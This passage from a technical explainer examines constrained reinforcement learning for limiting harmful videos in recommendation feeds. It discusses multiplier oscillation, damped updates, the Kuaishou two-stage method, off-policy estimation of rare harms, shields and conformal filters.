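If no policy can meet the limit, the multiplier keeps growing. For example, if the operator tightens the limit to 0.04%, even ordinary videos exceed it. With a step size of 10,000, the multiplier then grows by 1 at every step, but the feed gets no safer. *Reward Constrained Policy Optimization* allows for a ceiling on $\lambda$, which keeps the multiplier finite but doesn't make the videos in the catalogue any less harmful. An operator who sees the multiplier climb for weeks should check whether the limit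 is achievable.

The result also assumes a single, fixed pattern of user reactions. *Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality* (2025) considers a stricter requirement, that the policy meet its limit under the worst of a range of possible reactions, and gives an example in which the gap is no longer zero. A platform that wants a safety margin because it doesn't know exactly how users will react can't rely on the multiplier alone to find the best policy.

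### Why the feed keeps switching

Even when the theorem holds, the update may never settle on a policy. Suppose the two-video feed has a step size of 10,000 and the recommender finds the best policy for the current multiplier at each step. An all-borderline step exceeds the limit by 1.9 percentage points and adds 190 to the multiplier, while an all-ordinary step is 0.05 points under the limit and subtracts only 5.

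When the multiplier is 765, borderline videos are worth more than ordinary ones, so the feed shows only borderline videos and the multiplier jumps to 955. The feed then shows only ordinary videos for 38 steps, until the multiplier is back at 765. The feed therefore shows borderline videos in one step out of 39, and the violating-view rate averages exactly 0.1%. During that one step, the rate is 2%, twenty times the limit. If a step lasts a day, everyone who opens the app that day gets a feed of borderline videos.

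A smaller step size doesn't change the proportion of steps up to steps down. With a step size of 100, the multiplier rises by 1.9 or falls by 0.05, which is still one step up for every 38 down. The multiplier also takes longer to reach the right level. If it started at zero, the feed would show only borderline content for 405 steps, compared with five at the larger step size. Starting the multiplier too high is safer, because the only loss is some watch time while it comes down.

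*State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* proves that this behaviour is a general risk. If the updates continue forever, the costs the system actually incurs meet the limit in the long run, and the average reward falls short of the best by at most $\eta B^2/2$, where $B$ is the largest possible difference between a single step's cost and the limit. In the two-video feed, with the predicted probability of a violation as the cost, $B$ is 0.019 and the shortfall is at most 1.8 seconds per view at a step size of 10,000. But if the updates stop at a chosen step, that step's policy may not be a good one. The paper's solution is to train one policy that takes the multiplier as an extra input, and to keep updating the multiplier after deployment.

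That is awkward for a platform that wants to test a version of its recommender and then release it unchanged. In this simple example, the operator can instead store the last 39 policies and draw one at random for each view. Each user then gets the steady mix of 2.56% borderline videos.

*Regret-Aware Policy Optimization* (2026) describes a related failure called "replay". A temporary penalty suppresses content after reports of harm, but once the penalty has faded and a similar situation comes up, the same policy spreads the same kind of content again. In the two-video feed, this happens whenever the multiplier drops below 769.

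### Damping the swings

A neural network changes its policy gradually, so real training tends to produce gradual swings instead of the sudden jumps in the example. According to the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the policy can break the limit if the multiplier adjusts too slowly and becomes overcautious if it adjusts too strongly.

Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020), in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, traced the swings to the form of the update. The ordinary multiplier is a running total of past excesses. It is still low when violations begin, and it stays high after they have stopped. Engineers know the problem from thermostats and autopilots, and Stooke and colleagues borrowed the standard remedy. In simplified form, with $e_k = J_c(\pi_k) - d$ as the excess at step $k$:

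$$\lambda_k = \max\Big(0,\; K_P\, e_k + K_I \sum_{j \le k} e_j + K_D\,\big(J_c(\pi_k) - J_c(\pi_{k-1})\big)\Big)$$

The middle term is the same running total as before. The $K_P$ term responds to the current excess over the limit and disappears as soon as the feed is back at the limit. The $K_D$ term raises the penalty weight when harm is rising, even before it crosses the limit.

Stooke and colleagues reported the best results to date on Safety Gym, a set of simulated robot tasks. However, *Saute RL* (2022) found no significant difference between the damped version and an ordinary Lagrangian method, even after a lot of tuning. In one task, where a simulated car drives to a goal past hazards, the damped version had a lower average cost (13.7, against 16.7), but one run in a hundred had a cost of at least 83, against 64 for the ordinary method. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Enhance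 the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods*, also found that oscillation and frequent violations persist with both the ordinary and damped updates. Their controller, which estimates disturbances and compensates for them, cut violations by up to 74%.

However, no controller can stabilise the two-video feed by adjusting the multiplier alone, because no multiplier value makes the 2.56% mix the only best policy. Adding a penalty on the square of any excess over the harm limit can stabilise it, and *Structural Dual Adaptation for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists a method of this kind. Used alone, a multiplier of 700 would produce an all-borderline feed, and a squared penalty with a coefficient of 3.85 million left the violating-view rate at 0.11%. Together they bring the rate to 0.101%, and the remaining excess shrinks to zero as the multiplier rises towards 769.

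### Two standard algorithms

*Reward Constrained Policy Optimization* (RCPO) updates three components at different speeds. The critic, a network that estimates the expected penalised return from each state, learns fastest. The policy, called the actor, learns more slowly from the critic's estimates. The multiplier, which sets the weight of the penalty, changes slowest, so the policy has time to adapt to each new value. Under certain assumptions, the process converges to a policy within the limit, though not necessarily the best one.

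The researchers tested RCPO on six simulated robots whose average motor torque had to stay below 25%. A fixed penalty weight was a poor substitute for a learned one. A weight of 0.1 was too low for the humanoid robot, which averaged 28.5% torque, and far too high for a running robot, which averaged 13.9% and earned a reward of −0.4. With a learned weight, the running robot earned 1,547 at 26.7% torque. Three of the six robots trained with RCPO, including the running robot, ended slightly above the limit.

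RCPO is free to break the limit while it learns. Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017), in *Constrained Policy Optimization*, wanted every intermediate policy to come close to satisfying it. Their algorithm, CPO, considers only new policies that differ little from the current one, and chooses the one with the highest estimated reward among those whose estimated cost is within the limit. If $\delta$ is the largest average change it permits, measured by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the two policies' choices, then the true cost after an update is at most

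$$d + \frac{\sqrt{2\delta}\,\gamma\,\epsilon_c}{(1-\gamma)^2}$$

where $\epsilon_c$ is the largest change in expected cost that the new choices would bring in any single state.

This guarantee is very weak for a feed. If $\gamma = 0.9$, a limit of 0.1% on the violating-view rate corresponds to $d = 0.01$. With $\delta = 0.01$, an update that switches even one kind of user from ordinary to borderline videos gives $\epsilon_c = 0.0195$ and a bound of 0.26. That is higher than the 0.2 that would result from showing everyone only borderline videos. CPO may do much better than its bound, but an operator who wants assurance about each release would have to measure the new policy's violating-view rate directly.

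### How watch time drowns out rare signals

*Two-Stage Constrained Actor-Critic for Short Video Recommendation*, from Kuaishou, reports the most thorough test of a constrained recommender on real users. The method maximises watch time while trying to protect other signals, all of which come from users rather than moderators. It is still relevant to moderation because some of those signals occur rarely.

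Every view produces a watch time, but likes, shares and comments may not appear for dozens of views. *Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Short Video Recommendation* (Cai, Zhan and colleagues, 2022), an earlier version of the work, explains that a single critic trained to predict a weighted sum of all these signals can neglect the rare ones. A signal that occurs once in 2,100 views and is weighted at 769 seconds, as in the two-video feed, adds only 0.37 seconds to the average view, while watch times vary by tens of seconds. The critic can therefore make nearly all of its predictions accurate by learning watch time alone. Raising the multiplier then puts more weight on a signal that the critic has barely learned to predict.

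The Kuaishou researchers therefore give each signal its own critic, which can have its own discount factor. On one day of data from the platform, separate critics predicted watch time and interactions slightly better than a joint one. The correlation with the actual totals rose by 0.19% for watch time and 0.14% for interactions, which the team considers significant at its scale.

Other fields also use separate critics. *RobotKeyframing* (2024) uses them to train a legged robot on a mixture of frequent and rare rewards, and the safe reinforcement learning methods that *SGPC* (2026) describes routinely train one critic for reward and another for cost. *RobotKeyframing* also rescales each critic's output before adding the outputs together. If an operator does the same, the multiplier no longer measures seconds of watch time per violation.

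### One policy for each signal, then one for watch time

With separate critics, developers must still choose several multipliers, and testing each combination takes a full training run. The Kuaishou method avoids most of this search by splitting training into two stages.

In stage one, each secondary signal $i$ gets its own policy $\pi_i$, trained as if nothing else mattered. Its critic $V_i$ learns to predict the discounted total of the signal. After each view, the researchers compute the advantage, which is how much better things went than the critic expected:

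$$A_i = r_i + \gamma_i V_i(s') - V_i(s)$$

Here $s'$ is the state after the view. Training makes choices with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely.

Stage two trains the policy that users will actually get. It maximises the advantage in watch time, $A_1$, on condition that the policy stays within a set KL divergence of every stage-one policy. This problem has an exact solution. Setting the derivative of its Lagrangian to zero gives

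$$\pi^*(a \mid s) \;\propto\; \prod_{i \ge 2} \pi_i(a \mid s)^{\lambda_i/\Lambda}\; \exp\!\left(\frac{A_1}{\Lambda}\right), \qquad \Lambda = \sum_{i \ge 2} \lambda_i$$

The product is a weighted geometric average of the stage-one policies, and the exponential shifts it towards videos that people watch for longer. The final network learns to imitate $\pi^*$.

Suppose a single stage-one policy, trained for safety, shows borderline videos 1% of the time. In the two-video feed, a borderline video has an advantage of 15 seconds over an ordinary one. The final policy shows borderline videos in 1.3% of views with $\lambda = 50$, 2.7% with $\lambda = 15$, and 16.9% with $\lambda = 5$. If a new trend raises the advantage from 15 seconds to 16, the share at $\lambda = 15$ rises from 2.7% to 2.9%. A fixed penalty in the reward would have made the feed switch from never showing borderline videos to always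 showing them.

But the calculation no longer includes the harm limit. The three settings have violating-view rates of about 0.08%, 0.10% and 0.38%, and the method gives the operator no way to choose among them. The Kuaishou team formulates its problem with a minimum level for every secondary signal, then sets all the multipliers to the same value by hand because that is more practical in production. Staying close to the stage-one policies keeps the signals from collapsing. An operator with a real harm limit would have to restore the multiplier update, which adjusts $\lambda$ according to the measured violating-view rate.

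### Results on KuaiRand

KuaiRand is a public dataset from a video app, with 68 million records from 26,858 users. Users can reject a video by marking it "hate". This signal occurs in 0.048% of the records, compared with 1.61% for likes, so it is the closest thing in the data to a rare harm. The researchers restricted the test to the 150 most-viewed videos and compared each method with a policy that imitates the recommender that produced the data.

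| Method | Watch time, reweighted score | Hate, reweighted score | Hate, ranking score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lagrangian method, one critic | +1.7% | +28.1% | +2.5% |
| Lagrangian method, separate critics | +1.1% | −8.5% | −7.4% |
| Two-stage method | +2.2% | −18.8% | −1.2% |
| Pareto method (no main goal) | −7.4% | −57.0% | +3.8% |
| Supervised model, no reinforcement learning | −0.1% | −12.7% | −7.8% |

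The single-critic method, which the team calls RCPO, increased watch time, but hate also rose by more than a quarter, as one would expect when a learner can't detect the rare signal. Separate critics alone reversed the increase in hate, and the second stage improved on that result while also producing the most watch time.

For moderation, the first two rows matter most. A moderator label is even rarer than a hate tap, so adding it to watch time and training one critic on the sum would probably fail in the same way. A cost model helps by predicting a value for every view. Those values should still have a separate critic, because they are small (0.0005 or 0.02) compared with watch times of 30 or 45 seconds.

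The live test at Kuaishou compared three methods with the platform's existing ranking model. The team trained each for a couple of days, then froze it and measured one day of use:

| Method | Watch time | Shares | Downloads | Comments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lagrangian method, one critic | +0.31% | −0.71% | +0.15% | −1.31% |
| Stage one only (interactions) | +0.12% | +5.01% | +1.95% | −0.10% |
| Both stages | +0.38% | +3.38% | +1.73% | −0.62% |

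The team considers changes of 0.1% in watch time and 1% in interactions significant, and has since launched the two-stage method across the platform. The single-critic method again increased watch time but did little for the rarer signals. Comments fell under every method, which the researchers attribute to a natural conflict with watch time. The live test did not measure hate, so the evidence that the two-stage method reduces it comes only from old logs.

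### Estimating rare harm from old logs

The first score in the KuaiRand table comes from off-policy evaluation, which reweights old logs. The researchers' version caps each weight at a constant $k$ and divides by the total:

$$\frac{\sum w\, r}{\sum w}, \qquad w = \min\left\{k,\; \frac{\pi(a \mid s)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(a \mid s)}\right\}$$

The cap keeps a few views with very large weights from dominating the result. The formula treats each view separately, so it measures the response to the next video in situations that the old policy produced. It does not measure how the new policy would change the rest of the session, and accounting for that effect was the reason for using reinforcement learning.

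Rare harms make both problems worse. Suppose the old feed showed borderline videos in 0.5% of views, and a new policy would show them in 2.56%, which puts it exactly at the harm limit. Each logged borderline view then has a weight of 5.13. If moderators label 10,000 random views from the log, they should find about one violation among the borderline videos and five among the rest, which gives an estimated violation rate of 0.1% for the new policy. But more than a third of the time, they will find no borderline violation, and the estimate will drop to 0.05%. If they find two, it will rise to 0.15%.

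Capping the weights makes the estimate steadier but biased. With a cap of 2, the estimate for the new policy would average 0.07%, well within the limit, even with a log of a million fully labelled views. The cap only affects videos that the new policy favours more than the old one did, so the estimate understates the harm if the policy has moved towards risky material. Videos the old policy never showed aren't in the log, so they can't be reweighted. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) makes this point about YouTube's REINFORCE recommender, which depends on the same kind of correction.

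Moderators can judge a video before any user sees it, whereas the platform has to show a video to a user to find out whether they would reject it. Engineers can therefore take 38,000 logged requests, record what the new policy would have chosen for each, and send those choices to moderators. This estimates the violating-view rate to within about 0.03 percentage points, without reweighting the data or showing users the videos. However, the estimate covers only the situations that the old feed led users into.

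### Do the results hold up?

The second score for hate in the KuaiRand table is discounted cumulative gain, which depends on how high a policy ranks the videos that drew each response. The methods rank differently on this score. The two-stage method reduces hate by only 1.2%, less than separate critics alone. The Pareto method, which looks for a balance where no signal can improve without another getting worse, is best on the first score but worst on this one. A supervised model with no constraint does well on both.

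Hate rises with a single critic and falls with separate critics under both measures, but the second stage's advantage appears under only one. Neither score comes with a margin of error, and the differences are small in absolute terms. After reweighting, the two-stage method's 18.8% reduction is a drop from 230 to 187 hate signals per million views.

Comparing the paper's two versions gives another reason for care. Both report a test on 257,932 hotel reviews, where the main goal is the overall rating. In the first version, Cai and colleagues list eight scores under DDPG, a general-purpose algorithm. The same scores appear under RCPO in the version from a year later, and the scores first listed under RCPO appear there under RCPO with separate critics. This may only be a clearer choice of names, but it means that "RCPO" refers to different algorithms in the two versions. Neither comparison shows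 how the original RCPO algorithm, whose multiplier adapts during training, would perform. The later version comes with public code and data, so others can repeat the offline tests, but only Kuaishou can repeat the live one.

Good offline results often fail to hold in live use. *Adaptive Loss Balancing for Noise-Robust GRPO in Generative Recommendation* (2026) reports a recommender that scored better on some offline reward measures but produced no significant change in the main engagement figures over about two weeks of live testing. *NEXT* (2026), a paper on a short-video recommender, argues that common offline measures reward a system for replaying what users already watched and penalise sensible new suggestions. The same doubt applies to safety research on ranking. The thesis *Safe, Efficient, and Robust Reinforcement Learning for Ranking and Diffusion Models* (2025) presents methods that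 limit the risk of deploying a new ranker that performs worse than the old one, but tests them only with simulated clicks.

### Newer constrained recommenders

Several recommenders from 2026 use constraints, mostly to protect quality. *LWGR* (2026) adjusts a multiplier with the same update as above, but it limits how far the new model may fall behind a reference model. *Recommendation as Generation* (2026), which generates videos as well as recommending them, makes user feedback the main objective and sets thresholds for video quality and for how well a video matches the user's interests.

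*RecGPT-V3 Technical Report* (2026) describes a model that earns its main reward, a predicted click rate, only if its output reaches minimum scores for alignment, diversity and length. A similar gate on predicted safety cost would be simple to add, and no amount of engagement could make up for failing it. But it would judge each output alone, as a filter does, so it could not hold the violating-view rate of a whole feed at a chosen level.

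Recommenders that use negative feedback directly tend to treat it as a fixed penalty. *HGenPush* (2026), a recommender for push notifications, adds 2 points for a valid play, subtracts 5 for a dislike and subtracts 10 for a report. Five plays therefore offset one report, and this ratio stays the same however many reports there are. *NEXT* instead checked negative feedback and safety during its live tests, and found no statistically significant deterioration while watch time rose by 0.53%. This is weak evidence of safety for rare harms, because a test can easily be too small to detect a change in them.

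YouTube comes closest to enforcing a limit, though it doesn't use reinforcement learning. *ACT* (Chang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that keeps secondary measures above set levels when engineers change something else. For a small fraction of requests, YouTube shows two randomly chosen candidates in prominent positions. The system replays these pairs under many possible ranking weights, estimates each measure from the videos that would have ranked higher, and picks the smallest weights that meet every level. It repeats the search regularly, for example daily.

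In a live test, Chang and colleagues deliberately used a model known to lower one measure, which they describe only as a video property. The measure fell by 13.4% with a fixed weight and by 2.25% with the automatic search. Routine retraining alone typically moves it by 0.8%, so the system corrected most of the drop but missed its target. Across 100 past experiments, the system's offline estimates correlated at 0.82 with the live results.

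The same search could enforce a limit on the violating-view rate if moderators labelled the videos in the random pairs. It avoids the swings of a multiplier because it tests each set of weights before using it. However, it can't plan a session, because each pair is a single choice between two videos.

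## Can harmful recommendations be ruled out instead of kept rare?

A limit on expected cost allows some violating views by design, but an operator may want to allow none for footage of a real killing. *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Shen and Sui, 2024) orders limits from those that hold on average to those that hold with certainty at every step. Stricter limits require more knowledge about each video, and for most new uploads a platform has only a probability that the video violates its rules.

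### From average limits to certain ones

*Reinforcement Learning with Almost Sure Constraints* (2021) shows that a limit on average damage can allow much more damage in individual runs. In its example, a program earns one point and does one unit of damage each time it moves left, and the run ends when it moves right. If expected damage may not exceed five units, the best policy moves left with probability 5/6 at every step. About one run in six then does no damage, and about one in seven does more than ten units. If the limit must hold in every run, the best policy moves left exactly five times and then ends the run. Both policies earn five points on average, so the stricter limit does not lower the average score in this example.

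A limit that holds with high probability lies between the two. It is hard to enforce directly, but Wachi and colleagues describe an indirect way, which is to limit the expected number of violating views in a session. The probability of at least one violating view can't exceed that number, so the same limit applies to the share of sessions that contain any.

Suppose the average predicted probability of a violation has to stay within the 0.1% limit in every session of the two-video feed. An ordinary video, at 0.05%, is 0.05 percentage points under the limit, and a borderline one, at 2%, is 1.9 points over. A session can therefore include one borderline video only if it is at least 39 videos long, so someone who watches 20 sees none. If the limit applies to every view, the feed can never show a borderline video, and it loses the 0.4 seconds of watch time per view that the best permitted mix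 added.

These limits are guaranteed to hold only for the predicted cost. One in 2,000 ordinary videos still breaks the rules, so a feed of them will contain violations. *Safe Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) studies limits that must hold with certainty even during training, for uses such as planetary exploration and healthcare. An equally strict limit on actual violations in a feed would exclude every video that might break the rules.

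### Shields and action masks

A shield is software that checks each action a policy proposes and blocks unsafe ones. When the policy chooses from a list, the shield can be an action mask, which marks every candidate as allowed or blocked. *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) defines a shield as a rule that gives a set of allowed actions for each state and doesn't change the policy's choice if it is in that set.

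A shield can do more than the final filter in X's feed because its allowed set depends on the state. For example, it can enforce a rule that no account under 18 gets more than two dieting videos in a row. After the second one, the mask blocks all dieting videos for the next view. The platform has a record of what it has shown, so it can apply this rule exactly, provided its labels identify the dieting videos.

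A shield also works while the policy is still learning. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compared agents with and without a shield in a simulated grid with patches of lava. The unshielded agent eventually earned a reasonable reward but kept falling into the lava throughout training. Shielded agents earned high rewards early and fell in only a few times. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* advises training the critic on the action that the shield let through, since the result gives little information about the one it blocked.

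*Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues, 2026) describes a shield that tracks a violation budget, the probability of a violation that the policy may still incur. Suppose a session starts with a budget of 2% and the platform always has some videos that are certain to be harmless. If the policy shows one borderline video, it uses the whole budget, and the shield allows only harmless videos for the rest of the session. If it shows an ordinary video first, about 1.95% remains.

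To calculate such budgets, a shield needs the probability that each action will lead to an unsafe state. *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025) assumes that the designer knows these probabilities. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues instead estimate a range for each one from data and plan for the worst value in it. In their experiments, a shield that used single best estimates could break the limit. Other methods don't need a model of the environment. *ProSh* (2025) uses a learned critic, and its guarantee depends on how accurate that critic's estimates are. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Option Shielding* (2026), Ascari, Tamassia and colleagues note that an earlier model-free shield checks only the next step or few steps. They train a critic to predict whether a longer sequence of actions will end safely.

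Looking ahead matters most for a machine that can reach a state where every action is dangerous, such as a car going too fast to brake. A feed rarely reaches such a state, because it can nearly always show a harmless video next. The difficulty is identifying which videos are harmless, and Hamel-De le Court and colleagues assume that unsafe states are already labeled.

### Show first or review first

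A mask either allows or blocks a video, but moderators may have cleared the video, removed it or not yet reviewed it. If the mask allows unreviewed videos, it rules out only the violations that moderators have already found. If it blocks them, the feed can still contain violations that reviewers mistakenly cleared. Suppose reviewers catch 90% of violations and never remove a harmless video. Then 0.2% of the borderline videos they clear still break the rules, twice the limit in the two-video feed. A second, fully independent review would cut this to 0.02%.

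When a platform shows videos before reviewing them, a slow review queue exposes viewers to harmful ones for longer. *Audit of takedown delays across social media reveals failure to reduce exposure* (2025) analysed removal times on five platforms. Removing illegal content within a day significantly reduced exposure, while removing it after more than 46 days made practically no difference. Most takedown rules also measure delay only from when someone reports the content, so they leave out the time it circulates before then.

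Withholding videos until they are reviewed hurts creators and the people who would have enjoyed their work, especially when the videos cover news or passing trends. Tight deadlines for reviewers shorten the delay but can lead to worse decisions and the removal of lawful speech. The takedown audit recommends immediate removal only in obvious cases.

Few large platforms could review everything before showing it. Lykouris and Weng's figures for Facebook imply 4 million posts a month per reviewer, so each reviewer would have to judge about 1.5 posts every second, day and night. An operator can instead hold back only the videos above some predicted probability of a violation and show the rest at once. The average risk of the videos shown without review is then known only if the predicted probabilities are accurate.

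### Learning about new videos

A recommender can learn whether people enjoy a new video only by showing it to some of them, which is called exploration. The first viewers of a harmful video are therefore part of an experiment, usually without knowing it.

Testing each upload on a small audience first limits how many people see harmful videos. A hypothetical platform has 1 million uploads and 1 billion views a day, and 0.1% of uploads break the rules. It shows each upload to 50 people, sends the most engaging tenth to reviewers, and distributes a video widely only after they clear it. The trials use 5% of all views and produce 50,000 views of violating videos a day, or 0.005% of the total. At ten seconds per video, reviewing 100,000 videos takes about 278 hours, which is a day's work for 35 people. The drawback is that 90% of uploads never get past 50 viewers. The operator can also exclude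 children and anyone who has asked to avoid sensitive material from the trials.

Another remedy is to keep the new policy close to the current one. If the new policy shows each video at most $\beta$ times as often as the current policy does in the same situation, and users arrive in the same situations as before, the violating-view rate can rise at most $\beta$-fold. This holds whichever videos turn out to be harmful, so the operator needs to know only the current rate. With borderline videos in 0.5% of views, the two-video feed has a violating-view rate of 0.06%, and a cap of 1.67 would keep it within the limit of 0.1%. If each update is compared only with the one before it, the increases compound. Five updates that each allow a 15% increase can double the rate, so every update should be compared with the same reference policy. New uploads need a separate allowance because the current policy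 has never shown them.

*Conformal Policy Control* (Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues, 2026) gives a method for choosing the cap from data. The method starts with a policy known to be safe, a more ambitious but untested policy, and a record of which of the safe policy's actions broke a constraint. It reweights that record to estimate the risk at each possible cap. It then starts from the strictest cap, adds a safety margin to each estimate, and loosens the cap only while every estimate so far is within the tolerance. Simply picking the loosest cap that looks safe would favour caps whose risk the data happen to understate. The guarantee holds for a finite amount of data, provided the world responds as it did before.

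Tests of the method covered medical question answering, choosing which data to label, and designing biological molecules. In molecule design, a moderate risk limit even improved the results, because the program wasted fewer attempts on molecules that could not be made. No test involved a recommender, and a feed is less stable than a laboratory because uploaders change what they post.

### What "safe" means in ranking research

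Shashank Gupta's thesis, *Safe, Efficient, and Robust Reinforcement Learning for Ranking and Diffusion Models*, offers a guarantee for new rankers, but there "safe" means that the new ranking performs at least as well as the deployed one. It doesn't refer to harmful content. The first method maximises a cautious estimate of performance. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the true performance $U$ of a ranking policy $\pi$ satisfies

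$$U(\pi) \ge \hat{U}(\pi) - \sqrt{\frac{Z}{N}\cdot\frac{1-\delta}{\delta}\, d_2(\rho\,\|\,\rho_0)} - \sqrt{\frac{1}{N}\cdot\frac{1-\delta}{\delta}}$$

Here $\hat{U}$ is the estimate from $N$ logged interactions, $Z$ is the expected number of items a user looks at, and $d_2$ measures how differently the new and old rankings spread users' attention over the items. The penalty for differing from the old ranking is large when there is little data, and falls to a tenth of that size with 100 times as much data.

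In simulations on three search datasets, the safe method matched the deployed ranker after about 125, 350 and 400 interactions, while the standard method needed roughly 1,100, 10,000 and 11,000. Even the safe method did worse than the deployed ranker at the very start because, according to Gupta, it had to estimate that ranker's behaviour from logs.

The bound also assumes that users click in a particular way. Gupta's second method, proximal ranking policy optimization, drops this assumption and removes the incentive to move any item far from its old position. For example, moving an item from eighth place to above sixth might earn no more reward than moving it to sixth. Gupta then simulated hostile users, who mostly clicked on irrelevant results. An extended version of the first method got drastically worse as misleading data accumulated. The second method's performance fell by at most about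 10%, 12% and 20% on the three datasets. Its strictest setting showed no loss after about 400 queries, but it also prevented any improvement.

Whether a performance guarantee helps moderation depends on how performance is measured. If it is measured in clicks, a new ranker that shows more violating videos can pass as safe because people click on those videos. An operator would have to bound the violating-view rate separately.

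### A filter with a statistical guarantee

*You Don't Bring Me Flowers* (De Toni, Purificato and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to guaranteeing a limit on unwanted content in a real feed. It uses conformal risk control, a statistical method that sets a filter's threshold from past data so that the average error on new cases stays below a chosen level. The feedback comes from users, who tapped "do not recommend" or "report" on videos in the KuaiRand dataset. About 29% of users gave any such feedback during the month, and 60% of those users rejected fewer than one video in 1,000. Watch time did little to distinguish the rejected videos from the others.

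The filter keeps only videos whose score is at least $\lambda$, and a ranker picks the top 20 from what remains. The risk $R$ of a list is the fraction of its videos that the user rejects. To choose $\lambda$, the researchers set aside calibration data that played no part in training, calculated the average risk $\hat{R}(\lambda)$ over $n$ users' lists, and took the lowest threshold that satisfies

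$$\frac{n}{n+1}\,\hat{R}(\lambda) + \frac{1}{n+1} \le \alpha$$

where $\alpha$ is the highest acceptable risk. The added $1/(n+1)$ allows for the possibility that the next user rejects the entire list. With 999 calibration lists and $\alpha = 5\%$, the average risk in the calibration data has to be at most 4.9%. The expected risk for a new user is then at most 5%, however good or bad the scores are. Poor scores make the filter remove more videos, but they don't break the guarantee.

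The two main assumptions are that new users and lists resemble the calibration data, as if all were drawn at random from the same pool, and that a stricter threshold never increases the risk. The second assumption can fail because risk is the fraction of a list that is unwanted, which rises when the filter removes only harmless videos. A list of 20 with one unwanted video has a risk of 5%, and removing ten harmless videos raises it to 10%. De Toni and colleagues argue that removing videos can't increase the risk, but they mention a standard repair, which assigns each threshold the highest risk found at any stricter one. Prinster and colleagues' procedure also covers this situation because it doesn't require risk to fall steadily as the threshold becomes stricter.

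Removing videos also leaves gaps, and sometimes no threshold works. If the one unwanted video has the highest score, every threshold that removes it removes all the others too. De Toni and colleagues therefore fill the gaps with videos that the user has already seen and not rejected. When people saw such a video again without rejecting it, they watched for 10.5 seconds on average, compared with 2.7 the first time. In 0.11% of repeats, the user rejected the video only on the second showing, often after skipping it the first time, so the researchers reuse only videos that the user watched for longer than a set share of their length.

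The test covered 5,657 users and 117,695 videos, with four scoring models and ten runs of each. Every model met or exceeded the target reduction in unwanted videos. Removal alone sharply lowered ranking quality as the target became stricter, and replacement preserved more of it. Both methods lost some videos that people would have liked. Without the watch-time condition, replacement missed the target, and a very strict condition left too few videos to reuse. Meeting a target of zero unwanted videos required removing or replacing the whole list.

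The guarantee is an average over users. All users share one threshold, so people who reject many videos raise it for those who reject few. The guarantee also limits only the rejections users report, so someone who dislikes a video but swipes past it counts as satisfied.

### The same filter with moderator labels

Moderator labels would make replacement simpler because a violation applies to every user, while a user's rejection of a video applies only to that user. The platform could fill gaps from a shared stock of cleared videos, including for new users with no history. It should not reuse a video merely because someone watched it to the end, since people finish many videos that break the rules.

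Calibration would be harder because violations are much rarer than the rejections a filter can usefully target. For $\alpha = 0.1\%$, the term $1/(n+1)$ equals the whole allowance when $n$ is 999, so the filter would pass only if the calibration lists contained no violations. With 9,999 lists, the average risk in the calibration data could be up to 0.09%. At 20 videos per list, this would require about 200,000 labels, or 555 hours of review at ten seconds each. As in an audit, the lists have to be a random sample of what the feed would show, not items from the review queue.

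The guarantee also no longer holds if the recommender learns to favour violations that the filter misses, because new lists stop resembling the calibration data. The operator therefore has to recalibrate after each substantial update.

### Checking suitability before engagement

*SafeScreen* (Zhao, Gadiputi and Yuan, 2026) finds videos for people with dementia and shows a video only after it has passed a check against the viewer's sensitivities. When someone asks for videos about cars, for example, a language model first judges how risky the request is and asks a caregiver for permission if necessary. The system then retrieves three to five videos and writes five or six questions based on the person's profile, such as whether a video contains loud engine noise. A second model answers the questions from the images and sound, and gives the times at which it found the evidence. The system shows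 the first video that passes. If none passes, it shows nothing and explains why.

The researchers tested the system on 90 requests from 30 invented patients. It checked an average of 1.35 videos for simple and moderately difficult requests and 2.05 for risky ones. Its choice differed from YouTube's top search result in about 80% to 93% of cases. Zhao and colleagues present this as evidence that the system filters out content optimised for engagement, which is doubtful because the 80% comes from cases where the first video passed. The system had rejected nothing in those cases, so the difference must have come from how it searched.

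An automated judge gave the system 4.26 out of 5 for checking the relevant risks, and two researchers gave it 4.5 on a sample of 18 cases. These scores measure how thorough the checks were, not how many approved videos contained something that would have upset the patient. The system examined only the first five minutes of each video, so it would miss anything upsetting after that.

A short-video feed could check whole videos and store the answers for reuse, since most of the questions would be the same for many users. It would also need enough approved videos to keep a session going, whereas SafeScreen needs only one.

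## What if recommendations change what people want and what creators make?

The methods described so far limit how often a feed shows harmful videos. They treat users' tastes and the supply of videos as fixed, although a feed can change both. A recommender could meet this limit every day while its users come to prefer harmful material and look for it elsewhere, or while creators fill the platform with videos that stay just within the rules.

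### A feed that never shows a harmful video

Chee, Weinsberg and colleagues (2024), in *Harm Mitigation in Recommender Systems under User Preference Dynamics*, modelled a recommender that already meets the strictest possible limit, because it never shows a harmful item. At each step, the user either picks one of the recommended items or ignores them and picks from everything that exists, including harmful items on other sites. Each item has a score $s_v = e^{v \cdot u}$, where the vector $v$ describes the item and $u$ describes the user's tastes. If the recommended items have a total score of $s_E$, the user picks one of them with probability

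$$p_{\text{click}} = \frac{s_E}{s_E + c}$$

where a larger constant $c$ means that people ignore the feed more often. Users who ignore it choose among all items in proportion to their scores. If harmful items make up a share $q$ of the total score, the probability of a harmful choice is

$$p_{\text{harm}} = (1 - p_{\text{click}})\, q$$

The recommender maximises $p_{\text{click}} - \lambda\, p_{\text{harm}}$, with $\lambda$ as the penalty on harm. Chee and colleagues' first theorem is that the penalty has no effect on the best policy as long as tastes are fixed. In that case $q$ does not depend on what the feed shows, and the objective equals

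$$(1 + \lambda q)\, p_{\text{click}} - \lambda q$$

The best policy is the one that gets the most clicks, whatever the value of $\lambda$, so an engineer could add a heavy penalty on harm and end up with the same feed.

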